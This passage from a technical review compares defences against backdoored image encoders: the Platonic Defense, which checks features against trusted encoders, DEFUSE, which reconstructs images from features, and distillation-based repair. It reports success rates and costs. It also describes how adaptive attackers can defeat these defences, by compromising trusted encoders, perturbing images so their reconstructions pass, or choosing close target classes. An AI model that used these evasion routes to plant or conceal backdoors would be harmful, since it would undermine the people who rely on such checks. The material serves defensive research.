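where training sets α and β. With α = 10 and β = −5, an average similarity of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.98, and one of 0.1 gives 0.02. A low probability marks the input as suspicious.

A second version of the network corrects the features. During training, the program adds noise to the suspect encoder's features for clean images, and the network learns to recover the original features using the trusted encoders. For each query, the program applies this network repeatedly to obtain features that fit those of the trusted encoders.

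Chen and colleagues tested correction on a vision transformer with seven different backdoors. The average ASR fell from 99.18 to 3.43 per cent, accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60 to 66.49 per cent, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The noisy-alignment attack accounted for most of the remaining ASR, at about 18 per cent. The ASRs of the other six attacks add up to only about 6 percentage points, so the ASR of BLTO, which largely survived Han and colleagues' distillation, was at most about 6 per cent. The two studies used different encoders, but screening looks promising for backdoors that are hard to unlearn.

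Chen and colleagues also prove that an ideal detector separates matched from mismatched features by a margin that depends on how much information the encoders share. The proof assumes that the mismatched features come from another image chosen at random. An attacker can instead choose the target, and a trigger that makes wolves look like huskies may cause less disagreement than one that makes them look like trucks.

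An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to compromise the trusted encoders. In Chen and colleagues' tests with four trusted encoders, compromising two usually defeated the defence if SigLIP2 was one of them, with ASRs of 46 to 78 per cent. If SigLIP2 remained clean, the ASR was at most 0.5 per cent. The defence was also weaker against adversarial attacks, which alter each image separately and need no backdoor. On average, 36.32 per cent of these attacks still succeeded.

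### Reconstructing the image from its features

DEFUSE, from August 2026, checks what a suspect encoder's features represent by turning them back into an image. The defender adapts SDXL, a published image generator, to accept the features instead of a text prompt. For each query, SDXL generates an image, and DINOv2 compares it with the original. If a photograph of a dog produces an image of a banana, the similarity is low and the defence flags the input.

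The comparison has to be based on what the images mean, because features discard most of the detail needed to reproduce an image exactly. Against BadEncoder, DINOv2 similarity scored the triggered image lower than the clean one in 93.1 per cent of pairs, while comparing pixels ranked 68.9 per cent of pairs correctly.

Across seven attacks, DEFUSE caught between 75.5 and 98.0 per cent of triggered images, including 86.8 per cent for BLTO. Of the images it flagged, between 77.0 and 92.3 per cent were triggered. This share depends on how common triggered images are, and the tests appear to use equal numbers of triggered and clean images. If that is so, the BadEncoder results imply that DEFUSE flagged about 17 per cent of clean images. If one query in a thousand carried a trigger, 10,000 queries would produce about 9 correct alarms and 1,700 false ones. A service that rejected every flagged image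 would be almost unusable, but it could send flagged images to a different encoder instead.

DEFUSE is less useful for correcting inputs. When *DEFUSE* replaced triggered images with the generated pictures, ASR fell to 8.0 per cent or below for two attacks on CLIP, but accuracy rose only from zero to 22.0 and 28.4 per cent. The Platonic Defense averaged 54.80 per cent accuracy on triggered images for a similar pair of CLIP attacks.

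The paper also tests an attacker who makes small changes to an image so that its reconstruction looks more like the original. On 50 images, this reduced the share of correctly ranked pairs to 78 per cent. Adding random noise to the attacker's images brought it back up to 90 per cent. Poisoning up to 3.33 per cent of the images used to adapt the generator had little effect, probably because SDXL had already been trained on ordinary pictures.

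### Choosing by access and cost

| Defence | What the defender needs | Work before use | Extra work for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | The full training set | A search and at least one more pre-training run | None |
| Distillation | The weights and some clean images | A short training run | None |
| DECREE | The weights and some clean images | A search for a small pattern | None |
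| Platonic Defense | The encoder's features and trusted encoders | Training the comparison network | Two more encoders, and repeated steps for correction |
| DEFUSE | The encoder's features, an image generator and a trusted encoder | Adapting the generator | Generating an image and comparing it |

For a busy service, distillation takes much less computation than defences that process every input. SSLDefender took about three minutes to repair a small encoder, and each query then needed the same computation as before. The Platonic Defense runs two more encoders on every input, and its ten-step correction applies a network 36 times. That network processes only three feature vectors per image, so the 36 passes take roughly as many operations as two runs of a standard vision transformer. The total would be around five times the computation of the suspect encoder alone, and more with the usual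 20 steps. DEFUSE needs about 20 steps of a large image generator for each query, which probably takes far more computation. Neither the Platonic Defense paper nor the DEFUSE paper gives a time per query.

Screening also takes preparation. DEFUSE adapts its generator on more than a million images from 900 ImageNet categories. A customer who pays for each call to the suspect encoder would have to pay to extract features from all of these images, or adapt the generator on fewer and risk poorer detection.

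As with repair, screening makes sense only if the defender has a reason to keep the suspect encoder instead of switching to DINOv2 or SigLIP2. If that reason is better performance on a specialised task, the trusted encoders may represent the task's images less well. DEFUSE, with a generator adapted on ImageNet, caught 87 per cent of triggered chest X-rays but also flagged 17 per cent of clean ones.

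A defender who has the weights can use both distillation and screening. A repaired encoder may still have a backdoor that the defender can't measure, and screening could catch some of the inputs that activate it. The defender could then use those inputs as real examples of the trigger in another round of unlearning, without having to search for a substitute pattern. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

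There also appears to be no direct comparison between screening and distillation. Chen and colleagues compare the Platonic Defense with five other methods that work at query time, and *DEFUSE* compares its method with four detectors and filters. The second comparison includes DECREE, which was designed to judge whole encoders, but it measures how well each method identifies triggered images. DECREE's poor scores there are therefore not a fair test of whether it can detect a poisoned encoder that a defender has downloaded.
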